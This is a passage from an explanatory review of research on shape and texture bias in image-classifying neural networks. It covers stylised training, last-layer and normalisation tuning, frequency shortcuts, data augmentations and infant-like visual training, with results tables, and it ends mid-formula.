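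The second explanation is plausible because ordinary networks already contain some information about shape, which Hermann, Chen and Kornblith read from the networks' hidden layers. Artificial data show how a network can learn a cue without using it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes images, also used earlier by Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. In the training images, the harder picture always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% or 99% of the time.

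The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to the trained network's final features. It could identify the harder picture nearly as well as a network trained on that picture alone, but it did less well when the digit was perfectly reliable and the other picture was far more complex. A network that relies entirely on an easy cue for its answers, as Shah and colleagues' networks did, may therefore still have learned the harder one.

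The same study tested this idea on stylised images. The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer. The last layer only computes a weighted sum of the existing features for each class, so retraining it cannot create new features. The table compares this with training the whole network. Accuracy on corrupted photographs is again averaged over many kinds of damage.

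| Part trained | Training images | Shape bias | Photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Whole network | Both, then photographs | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

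Retraining only the last layer on stylised images raised the shape bias to 34.0%, almost the same as training the whole network on both kinds of image. Reweighting the existing features is therefore enough to produce a shift of that size, but the 81.4% that made Stylized-ImageNet well known required changes in the earlier layers.

With both kinds of image, retraining only the last layer raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by less than 1 point, while training the whole network raised it by 6 points. Most of the gain in robustness therefore depended on changing the earlier layers. The two networks' shape biases differ by only 4 points, so they barely reflect this difference in robustness.

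### Tuning only the normalisation layers

An experiment in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* falls between these extremes. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. They then froze its filters and trained it on stylised images, changing only two numbers per channel in the normalisation layers throughout the network: one that multiplies the channel and one that is added to it. A ResNet-18 has roughly 10,000 such numbers, compared with about 11 million in its filters.

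Accuracy on stylised images rose from 42% to 68%. The researchers also tested the network on 400 cue-conflict images whose shapes belonged to the 20 classes. It named the shape in 63 of them before the tuning and in 130 afterwards. In the 100 images whose textures also belonged to those classes, texture answers fell from 39 to 13.

A network whose filters were also trained on stylised images named the shape in 144 of the 400. Tuning the normalisation layers therefore produced 67 of the 81 extra shape answers, or about five sixths. This share may be too high, because the fully trained network's last round of training included ordinary photographs, which probably lowered its number of shape answers.

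Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks learn shape-based features but give them little weight. The experiment supports this, though the tuning can do more than change how much weight features get. In these networks, the step after normalisation replaces negative values with zero. If a channel has the values −1, 0 and 1, adding 1 gives 0, 1 and 2, which keeps the differences between them. Subtracting 1 gives −2, −1 and 0, which all become zero, so the differences are lost. Later filters then receive different inputs and may respond to combinations that had no effect on them before. Retraining the last layer is a stricter test of weighting. It had a smaller effect, although that experiment used 1,000 classes instead of 20.

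This adaptability extends beyond shape. Tuning the same layers on blurred photographs raised accuracy on such photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. Some of the improvement on stylised images may likewise come from adjusting to unusual brightness and contrast. This adjustment explains the doubling of shape answers less well, because the cue-conflict images came from a different style-transfer program.

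These results also affect how to interpret the 81% shape bias from 2018. Geirhos and colleagues started with weights already trained on photographs, so their network had some shape features before it saw a stylised image. It is unclear how many more it learned. If training on stylised images increases the weight on existing shape features, that could help to explain why, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks trained on style-transferred images had a high shape bias but were poor at detecting abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes.

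### Fine-tuning on photographs

Further training on photographs can shift a network's preference from shape back to texture. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, report that a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81.37%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs, its shape bias was 20.3% (reported as a texture bias of 79.7%), about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's.

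The fall may be smaller than those figures suggest. Chen and colleagues give no details of the fine-tuning, and their second network may be one that Geirhos and colleagues had released. That network was trained on photographs and stylised images together before it was fine-tuned, not on stylised images alone. The last-layer study measured a shape bias of 34.7% after this kind of joint training and 20.5% after the fine-tuning. If Chen and colleagues used this network, the fine-tuning removed about 14 points of shape bias, not 61. It still removed the whole increase over an ordinary network, even though it used a lower learning rate.

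Chen and colleagues also used Network Dissection to compare what individual channels detect. This method matches each channel to the concept whose labelled image regions best overlap with the channel's strong responses. The network trained on stylised images had more channels for colours and textures than an ordinary one, and fewer for objects and their parts. The fine-tuned network had fewer texture channels and more object and part channels. So the two networks differ in more than the weights in the last layer.

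The network with the stronger preference for shape had more texture channels, which seems odd, but the labels may be misleading. Chen and colleagues switched off channels one at a time in two versions of AlexNet and found that the "texture" channels contributed to both shape and texture answers. One of these channels responded to spirals and circles, which helped the network recognise clocks and car wheels.

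The change after fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the claim that stylised images force a network to learn shape, if learning shape means acquiring a lasting preference for it. Training on stylised images with shape labels penalises a network for following texture. In photographs, texture predicts the class again, so further training on them can restore its influence. The network's preference therefore tends to follow its most recent training data.

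Some effects of stylised training outlasted the preference for shape. After fine-tuning, the network scored 42.3% on corrupted photographs, 2.5 points above the ordinary network, although its shape bias was slightly lower. The last-layer study suggests that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer gave texture more weight. Retraining only the last layer of the fine-tuned network on stylised images could test this. If its shape bias rose well above the 34.0% that an ordinary network reached after the same retraining, it would probably have kept shape features that the ordinary network lacks. Otherwise, the extra robustness may have come from something else, such as the longer training.

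### Whether an early preference can last

No study since 2025 appears to have tracked how the shape bias of a network trained on stylised images changes during later fine-tuning. The closest is *Learning More by Seeing Less* (Li, Liu and Lee, 2025), which used line drawings. The researchers used a program to turn the photographs in STL-10, a ten-class dataset, into drawings without colour or surface detail. They then trained ResNet-18 on the drawings, on the colour photographs, or on one and then the other.

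| Training order | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| Drawings only | 10.7% | 62.6% |
| Drawings, then photographs | 73.6% | 29.5% |
| Photographs, then drawings | 13.4% | 66.9% |

Training on photographs after drawings cut the network's accuracy on drawings from 62.6% to 29.5%. It kept 13 points of its original 46-point advantage over a network that had never trained on drawings. It also chose the shape more often than that network on cue-conflict images from the seven categories that overlap with STL-10. When training began with photographs and moved to drawings, the network lost almost all of its ability to recognise photographs.

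Li, Liu and Lee take the difference between the two orders as evidence that features learned from drawings are more general. They may be right, but the network trained on drawings first also had an extra stage of training. Training first on images in the styles of Matisse, Mondrian and Picasso also helped the network learn from photographs, but less than training on drawings did. They don't report whether it left a preference for shape.

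The order of training may matter in people too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* suggests that infants' blurry vision makes them rely on the arrangement of shapes, and that this preference may persist as their vision sharpens. But an infant's vision improves gradually, whereas fine-tuning replaces one kind of image with another all at once.

A network can keep an early preference under some conditions. Mummadi and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, another standard CNN, on outline drawings and then on photographs alone. It named the shape in 164 of the 400 cue-conflict images, compared with 167 for a network that kept training on drawings as well and 55 for one trained only on photographs. But they had frozen the first layer, and during the training on photographs they randomly changed the mean and spread of the network's channels, which has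 much the same effect as changing the image's style. This made texture less reliable than in ordinary fine-tuning, so the training did less to push the network back towards it.

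## Frequency shortcuts after stylised training

A network that can no longer rely on texture might use a frequency shortcut instead of the object's shape. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, called frequencies, each with its own spacing and direction. The Fourier transform calculates each frequency's amplitude (its strength) and phase (where its stripes lie). To remove a frequency, a program sets its amplitude to zero and adds up the rest. If a network still labels zebras "zebra" when only a small set of frequencies remains, and gives many other things filtered the same way that label too, it has probably learned that set as a shortcut.

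Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2022) reported in *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* that frequency shortcuts often corresponded to textures, which suggests that stylisation should remove them. The same group tested this in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) and found that training on stylised images weakened one shortcut but strengthened another, which they attribute to shape.

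### What a network learns first

The researchers began with artificial images whose classes differed only in frequency. They split the frequency range into four bands and made four data sets of 32 × 32-pixel images. Each data set had the same four kinds of class but a different distinctive band.

| Class | Frequencies in its images |
|---|---|
| A | The other three bands, plus a fixed pattern of eight frequencies that no other class has |
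| B | The other three bands |
| C | All four bands |
| D | The distinctive band only |

ResNet-18 learned class D first in every data set, even when its images contained only the highest frequencies. Class A came next. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a smaller ResNet also learned D early. A network therefore learns first from the frequencies that best separate the classes, whether they are low or high.

Wang and colleagues then deleted two of the four bands from the test images. In two of the data sets, accuracy on class C changed by only one percentage point. They call this a shortcut because the network needed only some of the four bands in class C images. But classes B and C differ only in whether the distinctive band is present, so a network that checks for it has learned everything it needs to tell them apart. The experiment is better evidence about the order of learning than about shortcuts.

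The result seems to contradict a well-known theory that networks learn low frequencies first. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, explain that the theory uses "frequency" in another sense. It concerns how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how quickly brightness changes across a picture. For frequencies in pictures, they use an equation from earlier work on simplified CNNs, which in slightly shortened notation is

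$$\frac{dk_j}{dt} = c\,k_j\,m_j\,(s-a)$$

Here k_j is the squared strength of frequency j in one of the network's filters, and m_j is the strength of that frequency in one of the main patterns that link images to classes. The term s is the pattern's strength in the data, a is how much of it the network has already learned, and c is a constant. Because k_j also appears on the right-hand side of the equation, growth compounds. In the time one frequency takes to grow tenfold, another that is twice as strong in the pattern grows a hundredfold. Networks often learn low frequencies first because these are usually the strongest in photographs, but the order depends on the data.

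Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet-10, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They compared each class's average amplitude at every frequency with that of the other nine classes. Zebra photographs were unusually strong in the middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird photographs were weak at almost every frequency. ResNet-18 learned these two classes fastest.

### Finding a shortcut by removing frequencies

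To find out which frequencies a trained network uses for a class, the researchers follow five steps:

1. Take the test images of one class, such as zebras.
2. Remove one frequency from all of them and record how much the network's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) rises.
3. Put that frequency back and repeat the test with every other frequency.
4. Keep the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. These form the dominant frequency map for zebras.
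5. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only those frequencies remain, and count how often the network answers "zebra".

The last step gives a hit rate, the share of filtered zebra images that the network still calls zebras, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other filtered images that it calls zebras. A high hit rate alone could mean that the remaining frequencies are good evidence of a zebra. When both rates are high, the network answers "zebra" whether or not the picture contains one, and Wang and colleagues count this as a shortcut. They set no exact threshold for either rate.

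### Zebras and Siamese cats

The researchers compared a ResNet-18 trained on photographs with one trained with added Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) augmentation. The two networks were almost equally accurate on unfiltered photographs, at 92.0% and 91.6%. The table shows the six classes with the most notable results on filtered images.

| Class | Hits, ordinary network | False alarms, ordinary network | Hits, SIN network | False alarms, SIN network |
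|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80% | 11.8% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Container ship | 54% | 18.9% | 6% | 6.2% |
| Hummingbird | 40% | 2.0% | 18% | 1.1% |
| Siamese cat | 80% | 3.6% | 98% | 54.7% |
| Golden retriever | 2% | 0.4% | 60% | 8.2% |
| Airliner | 8% | 0.4% | 46% | 12.7% |

The zebra and container-ship results support the case for stylised training. The ordinary network could recognise most zebras from 5% of the frequencies, presumably by their stripes, but the SIN network could not.

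The problem is the Siamese cat class. With 50 test images per class, the SIN network recognised 49 of the filtered cats, but it also labelled 246 of the 450 other images "Siamese cat". Only about one in six of its "Siamese cat" labels was right, compared with 40 out of 56 for the ordinary network.

Other augmentations also replaced one shortcut with another. After training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a photograph, the hit rate fell to 16% for zebras but rose to 88% for container ships, which had a false-alarm rate of 24%.

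### How reliable the filtered test is

The ordinary network's 80% and the SIN network's 6% in the table come from differently filtered zebra images, because each network has its own frequency maps. The lower score could mean that the SIN network needs more than a few frequencies to recognise a zebra, or that the method was worse at finding the frequencies this network uses. Testing both networks with both sets of maps would help to separate these explanations.

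The results also depend on how many frequencies remain. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 1% and 10% of the frequencies and report the results in their appendix. The table shows the SIN network's hit rates at all three cut-offs, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

| Frequencies kept | Zebra | Siamese cat | Ox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% (0.2%) | 88% (42%) | 74% (40%) |
| 5% | 6% (0.2%) | 98% (55%) | 6% (5%) |
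| 10% | 66% (5%) | 88% (10%) | 94% (39%) |

With 10% of the frequencies, the SIN network recognised two thirds of the zebras again and misclassified far fewer other images as Siamese cats. For oxen, the network appears to have a strong shortcut at 1% and 10% but none at 5%. A stable property of the network should not disappear and return like this, so any conclusion based on one class at one cut-off is weak.

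One possible cause is that the method tests each frequency while all the others are present. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing either one has little effect, because the network can use the other. Both then get low scores even if the network needs one of them. The filtered pictures are also unlike anything in training, and the network must still choose one of ten classes. It may default to "Siamese cat" when a picture is blurry, which would also fit the weakness on blurred images that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018. Wang and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the network gave under the other maps, so readers can't check this.

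Differences this large also occur without stylisation. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a hit rate of 16% for zebras and 54% for airliners, with a false-alarm rate of 22% for airliners. The scores come with no estimate of how much they vary between training runs, so some of the difference between the two ResNet-18s could be due to chance.

A further test partly addresses the problem of separate maps. The researchers trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-10, without stylised images, and showed it images filtered with the SIN network's maps. It recognised 82% of the Siamese cats, with a false-alarm rate of 22%, so the cat frequencies are informative for another network too. The transformer also recognised 92% of the container ships filtered with the SIN network's map, though the SIN network itself recognised only 6%. Evidently, a network's dominant frequency map doesn't show how well that network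 can use those frequencies on their own.

Later work makes it less likely that stylisation created the cat shortcut. The 2023 method is slow because a 224 × 224 image has about 25,000 frequencies, and testing each on 50 images takes about 1.25 million classifications per class. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a search fast enough to use on all of ImageNet. On ImageNet-10, they found a set of frequencies from which an ordinary ResNet-18 recognised 98% of Siamese cats, compared with 80% under the older method. The ordinary network could therefore match the SIN network's hit rate. However, Wang and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates, on which the two networks differed most in 2023, or test a network trained on stylised images.

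### The same shortcut on drawings and paintings

If a shortcut is harmful, it should cause errors on new kinds of image. To test this, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT (SCT stands for "shortcut tests"), which has ten classes related to those in ImageNet-10. Each class has 70 images in seven forms, including cartoons, paintings, sketches, sculptures and toys. Tabby cats replace Siamese cats, horses replace zebras and fishing vessels replace container ships. The researchers did not retrain the networks, so "Siamese cat" counts as the right answer for a tabby.

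With only the dominant frequencies left, the SIN network recognised 93% of the tabby cats but also labelled 74% of the other images as cats. The ordinary network's rates were 13% and 6%. On the unfiltered images, however, the SIN network had the higher average accuracy, at 48.7% compared with 36.7% for the ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues warn that a shortcut can create an illusion of better generalisation. A new test set may happen to contain the same shortcut, in which case the network scores well without having learned what the objects look like. On this reading, the SIN network does better on tabbies because their overall form resembles that of Siamese cats. Its accuracy on unfiltered tabbies was indeed 47%, compared with 27% for the ordinary network. (The paper prints 49%, but only 47% fits both its stated average and a class of 70 images.)

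The scores for the remaining classes support the other reading, that stylisation did improve recognition. Without the cats, average accuracy still rises from 37.8% to 48.9%, so the cat shortcut accounts for very little of the gain. Accuracy rose from 33% to 63% on Holstein cattle, from 41% to 60% on cars and from 43% to 64% on fishing vessels. The SIN network also mistook 4.8% of unfiltered images for cats, compared with 9.2% for the ordinary network. If the shortcut dominated its answers on unfiltered images, this figure should have gone up. The filtered test shows that a few frequencies are enough to produce the answer "cat" when nothing else is visible. In a complete picture of a fire truck, the other frequencies evidently provide enough evidence against that answer.

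Some of the other gains could come from shortcuts that the method missed, so the improvement doesn't prove that the network learned shape. In this test, the correct answer for a horse was "zebra". The ordinary network gave that answer for 2 of the 70 horses, and the SIN network gave it for none. Wang and colleagues blame a texture shortcut for the ordinary network's failure, because horses have a zebra's shape but no stripes. If stylised training had replaced that shortcut with knowledge of a zebra's shape, the SIN network should have done better.

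The horse test is also harsh. Wang and colleagues tested a network on pictures of a person in zebra-patterned clothes, a horse, and two blends of these pictures. The network gave "zebra" a probability of 99.8% for the clothes and 2.1% for the horse, which it classified as an ox. Adding 40% of the clothes picture to the horse picture raised the probability of "zebra" to 97.3%. Mistaking clothes for an animal is a clear failure. But stripes are the main visible difference between a zebra and a horse, and most people would also call a horse with painted stripes a zebra. A classifier that ignored stripes would be worse at recognising zebras.

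### Augmentations that target frequencies

In a study on training a network on one kind of image so that it works on others, He and colleagues also measured frequency shortcuts. They report that style augmentation leads networks to use more shortcuts. Their figures are averages over the ten ImageNet-10 classes, again with 5% of the frequencies kept.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Average hits | Average false alarms |
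|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| Style augmentation | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| AAUA alone | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| AAD alone | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| AAUA and AAD | 21.2% | 3.0% |

Only the false alarms support their claim about style augmentation, since the hit rate fell. This row also does not seem to be independent evidence, because it matches the averages of Wang and colleagues' published results for SIN. In those results, the whole rise in false alarms comes from one class, Siamese cats. Without that class, the false-alarm rate averages 3.9% for the SIN network and 4.1% for the ordinary one, so it is misleading to describe the rise as a general increase in shortcuts.

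AAUA and AAD are He and colleagues' own methods. Both change the amplitudes of an image's frequencies but keep the phases, which largely preserves where things are in the picture. AAUA, or adversarial amplitude uncertainty augmentation, works on the low frequencies. It gives their amplitudes a new mean and spread, as AdaIN does for feature maps, but it finds the new values in five small steps, each in the direction that makes the network's errors worse, rather than taking them from a painting. The typical variation among the images being processed together sets the size of the steps.

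Adversarial amplitude dropout (AAD) can delete any frequency. It calculates how much a small change in each frequency's amplitude would affect the network's error, and is more likely to delete the frequencies with the largest effect. The selection is partly random, so the network cannot adapt to one fixed filter. A further penalty encourages the network to give similar outputs for the original image and its altered versions.

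Each method used alone raised the false-alarm rate above that of ordinary training. He and colleagues suggest that when AAUA makes the low frequencies unreliable, the network learns shortcuts from the high ones. More generally, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that when data contain several shortcuts, reducing a network's reliance on some can increase its reliance on others. Stylisation could have the same side effect, since it targets texture and leaves other easy cues in place.

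However, networks with fewer measured shortcuts do not always generalise better. He and colleagues also trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. The complete method averaged 67.9%. Leaving out AAD reduced this by only 1.4 points, even though AAUA alone had raised false alarms on ImageNet-10. He and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut measure's reliability still needs study.

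Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, use the frequency maps for data augmentation. They first compute a map for each class from a trained ResNet-18. While training a new network, they filter a share of the images to keep only the frequencies that were dominant for another class. For example, a truck image might keep only the frequencies that the ResNet-18 used for birds. Since the label is still "truck", those frequencies no longer indicate "bird".

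On CIFAR-10, applying DFM-X to half of the images left a ResNet-18's accuracy unchanged at about 92% and raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 77.5% to 81.4%. AugMix did better, at 83.5%, and combining the two gave 84.6%. DFM-X helped least with blur. The researchers suggest that the network learned to use a wider range of frequencies, but they infer this from its robustness and do not report new frequency maps for it.

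### Texture is not the same as high frequency

High frequencies carry shape cues as well as texture, so the 2023 results don't necessarily show a move from texture to shape just because they show a move from high to low frequencies. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) gives the more common view that high frequencies typically capture texture and sharp transitions, but sharp transitions include the outlines of objects. Texture is often equated with high frequencies and shape with low ones, though not consistently. *Texture Bias Of CNNs Limits Few-Shot Classification Performance* (2019) calls texture a low-frequency feature in one paragraph and a high-frequency feature in the next.

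Texture can also have a low frequency. If a zebra's stripes repeat every 28 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, they complete 8 cycles across it. An image that wide can hold at most 112 cycles, so these stripes are near the low end. If the zebra is farther away and its stripes repeat every 4 pixels, they complete 56 cycles. The texture is the same in both pictures, but a filter that removes high frequencies could leave it intact in the first and erase it in the second.

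A texture bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network depends mainly on high frequencies. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports that CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 use low and middle frequencies much more than high ones. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore separately measure a network's shape bias, its accuracy when only certain frequencies remain, and the range of frequencies in which added noise does the most harm.

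More direct evidence comes from tasks in which the network has to recognise texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify images of human tissue, fabrics and types of ground, among other things. They removed frequencies from the training and test images and trained a new network each time. Removing many of the high frequencies made little difference for tissue and ground, which suggests that much of the useful texture information must lie at other frequencies.

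The networks trained on unfiltered images relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies. Removing the lowest one from the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 28 points on ground types and 24 on tissue. But when the researchers removed a small number of low frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy rose. It went from 84% to 88% on tissue, and the largest gain on any task was about 10 points. Fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, lowered accuracy much less for networks trained on the filtered images. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are objects, the same filtering raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

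Şirin and colleagues think the lowest frequencies mainly held shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but less useful than texture. If they are right, we can't equate low frequencies with shape or high frequencies with texture. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured a shift towards low frequencies after stylised training, but a network can make that shift without getting better at recognising objects by their shape.

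### When shape is the shortcut

Wang and colleagues describe the SIN network's Siamese cat shortcut as based on shape. They have some grounds for this. Siamese cat photographs have more low-frequency content than those of the other classes, the networks' maps for cats use more low frequencies, and stylisation makes colour and texture unreliable. But they identified the cue partly by looking at filtered pictures, which show only a blurry arrangement of light and dark areas. The network might be responding to the rough outline of a sitting cat, or just to a large rounded object in the middle of the frame.

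Either cue could work well on ImageNet-10, where the alternatives include airliners, trucks and container ships. A network may not need to learn about ears or whiskers to separate cats from these. It might then label a cushion with the same rough outline "Siamese cat". This would be a shortcut in the usual sense, even though the cue is the object's shape. One premise of the argument for stylisation is that a network that has learned shape will generalise, but whether it does depends on how much of the shape it has learned and which other objects share it.

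Such a rough cue might be less useful with more classes, since ImageNet contains several kinds of cat and many other small animals. Wang and colleagues expected the opposite in 2023, reasoning that a network is more likely to learn easy solutions when the task is harder. In their later study of the full ImageNet, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found frequency shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers, but these mostly matched textures. The shortcuts helped on new test sets that preserved texture and hurt on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. All of those networks were trained on ordinary photographs, where texture is available. It is still unknown whether shape-based shortcuts become common when a network trains on the full Stylized-ImageNet.

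## Cropping, blur and other augmentations

A network can acquire a high shape bias without training on stylised images. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2% by changing the colour, sharpness and cropping of ordinary photographs and adding noise.

The researchers first tested whether CNNs find shape hard to learn. One test used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of many small S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture, and both are equally informative. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and time. The researchers therefore looked to ImageNet training, rather than network design,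 for the source of texture bias.

### Random cropping favours texture

In standard ImageNet training, a program cuts a random piece covering 8% to 100% of each photograph on every pass and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. A small piece might show an elephant's flank without its outline, so Hermann and colleagues suspected that cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. They compared random crops with a fixed crop from the centre.

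| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Accuracy, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping lowered the shape bias of all four networks, which later summaries of the study can obscure. For example, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that augmentation can reduce texture bias. This is true of colour changes, blur and noise, but random cropping has the opposite effect.

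Random cropping also improves accuracy on photographs, probably because the network sees a different view on every pass. As the researchers raised the minimum crop from 8% to 64% of the picture, shape bias rose and accuracy fell. Geirhos and colleagues had used the standard random crops in 2018, so cropping had produced some of the texture bias that they used stylised images to correct. Its contribution was small, since ResNet-50 still favoured texture with centre crops.

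### Colour, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues tested six other augmentations one at a time, applying each to a random half of the training images. The table shows how often ResNet-50 then named the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. The last column comes from networks trained with centre crops and without mirroring, so its starting value differs from the 28.4% above.

| Augmentation | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Shape bias, centre crops |
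|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square) | 12.3% | 45.2% | 21.4% | 20.3% |
| Sobel filter (keeping mainly edges) | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 14.1% | 41.7% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 42.2% |

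Noise had the largest effect. It covers fine surface patterns with random speckle but leaves large outlines visible. Rotation and cutout don't change the texture in the parts of the image that remain. Rotating a photo of a cat, for example, changes the orientation of its outline but leaves the fur the same. With centre crops, rotation and cutout lowered the shape bias by 5 or 6 points.

With random crops, the Sobel filter mainly reduced texture answers, and with centre crops it changed nothing, even though it might seem the most direct way to teach shape. Hermann and colleagues write that the helpful augmentations had stronger effects with centre crops. Their figures support this for colour and noise, but not for blur or the Sobel filter.

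They then combined the augmentations, adding one at each step. The last column of this table gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
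| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more images altered | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the shape bias did not rise only because the network gave fewer texture answers. But the results on sketches are evidence against a general improvement in recognising shape. Colour distortion alone produced most of the gain in sketch accuracy, and the last three steps raised the shape bias by 26 points but sketch accuracy by less than one point. The loss of accuracy on photographs may have hidden some improvement, since a network that is worse at ImageNet overall should also do worse on sketches of its classes.

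The final network's top five predictions also included the right class for only 28.4% of stylised images, compared with 79.0% for Geirhos and colleagues' network, which was trained on such images. A network can therefore classify cue-conflict images by shape more often than by texture and still misclassify most stylised images.

### Training task, architecture and hidden layers

Texture bias might also come from the classification task. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog with similar outlines, and telling them apart may require information about their coats. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested networks that had learned from photographs without class labels. They froze each network's convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top, using ImageNet's labels.

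A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. As before, the ratio rose mostly because texture answers fell, from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of one photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained on ordinary labels with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, so the augmentations mattered more than the task.

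That network classified 76.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary network. Shape bias can therefore increase somewhat without reducing accuracy, though SimCLR's very long training schedule may have helped.

Architecture made less difference. Among 16 high-accuracy networks trained with the same settings, shape bias tended to rise with accuracy. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets each position weigh information from the positions around it, left the bias almost unchanged (20.2%, compared with 23.2%). Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%.

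The researchers also froze networks trained on photographs and trained simple classifiers on the outputs of their hidden layers to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Classifiers using AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of new images and the texture in 65.6%. Those using ResNet-50's last convolutional block identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Classifiers using later layers identified shape less accurately.

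This fits the earlier evidence that ordinary networks have shape features but give them little weight. But the classifier was trained separately on shape labels, so its success doesn't show that the original network combined the features the same way. The "shape" it found may also include local contours. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches learned the shape labels less well than the texture labels, so very small contours alone are probably not enough.

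### Training on an infant's view

Newborns see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade the training photographs, less and less as training proceeded. They call this a developmental visual diet, or DVD.

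The first step imitates visual acuity with Gaussian blur. For an image w pixels wide, the width of the blur is

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

where x is acuity written as a fraction. A person with 20/600 vision, roughly that of a newborn, must stand 20 feet from something that an adult with normal sight can make out at 600. In a 224-pixel image this gives a blur of about 9 pixels. For 20/20 vision it gives 0.3 pixels, which is hardly visible.

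The second step imitates contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences in brightness. The program splits the image into frequencies and deletes every one weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

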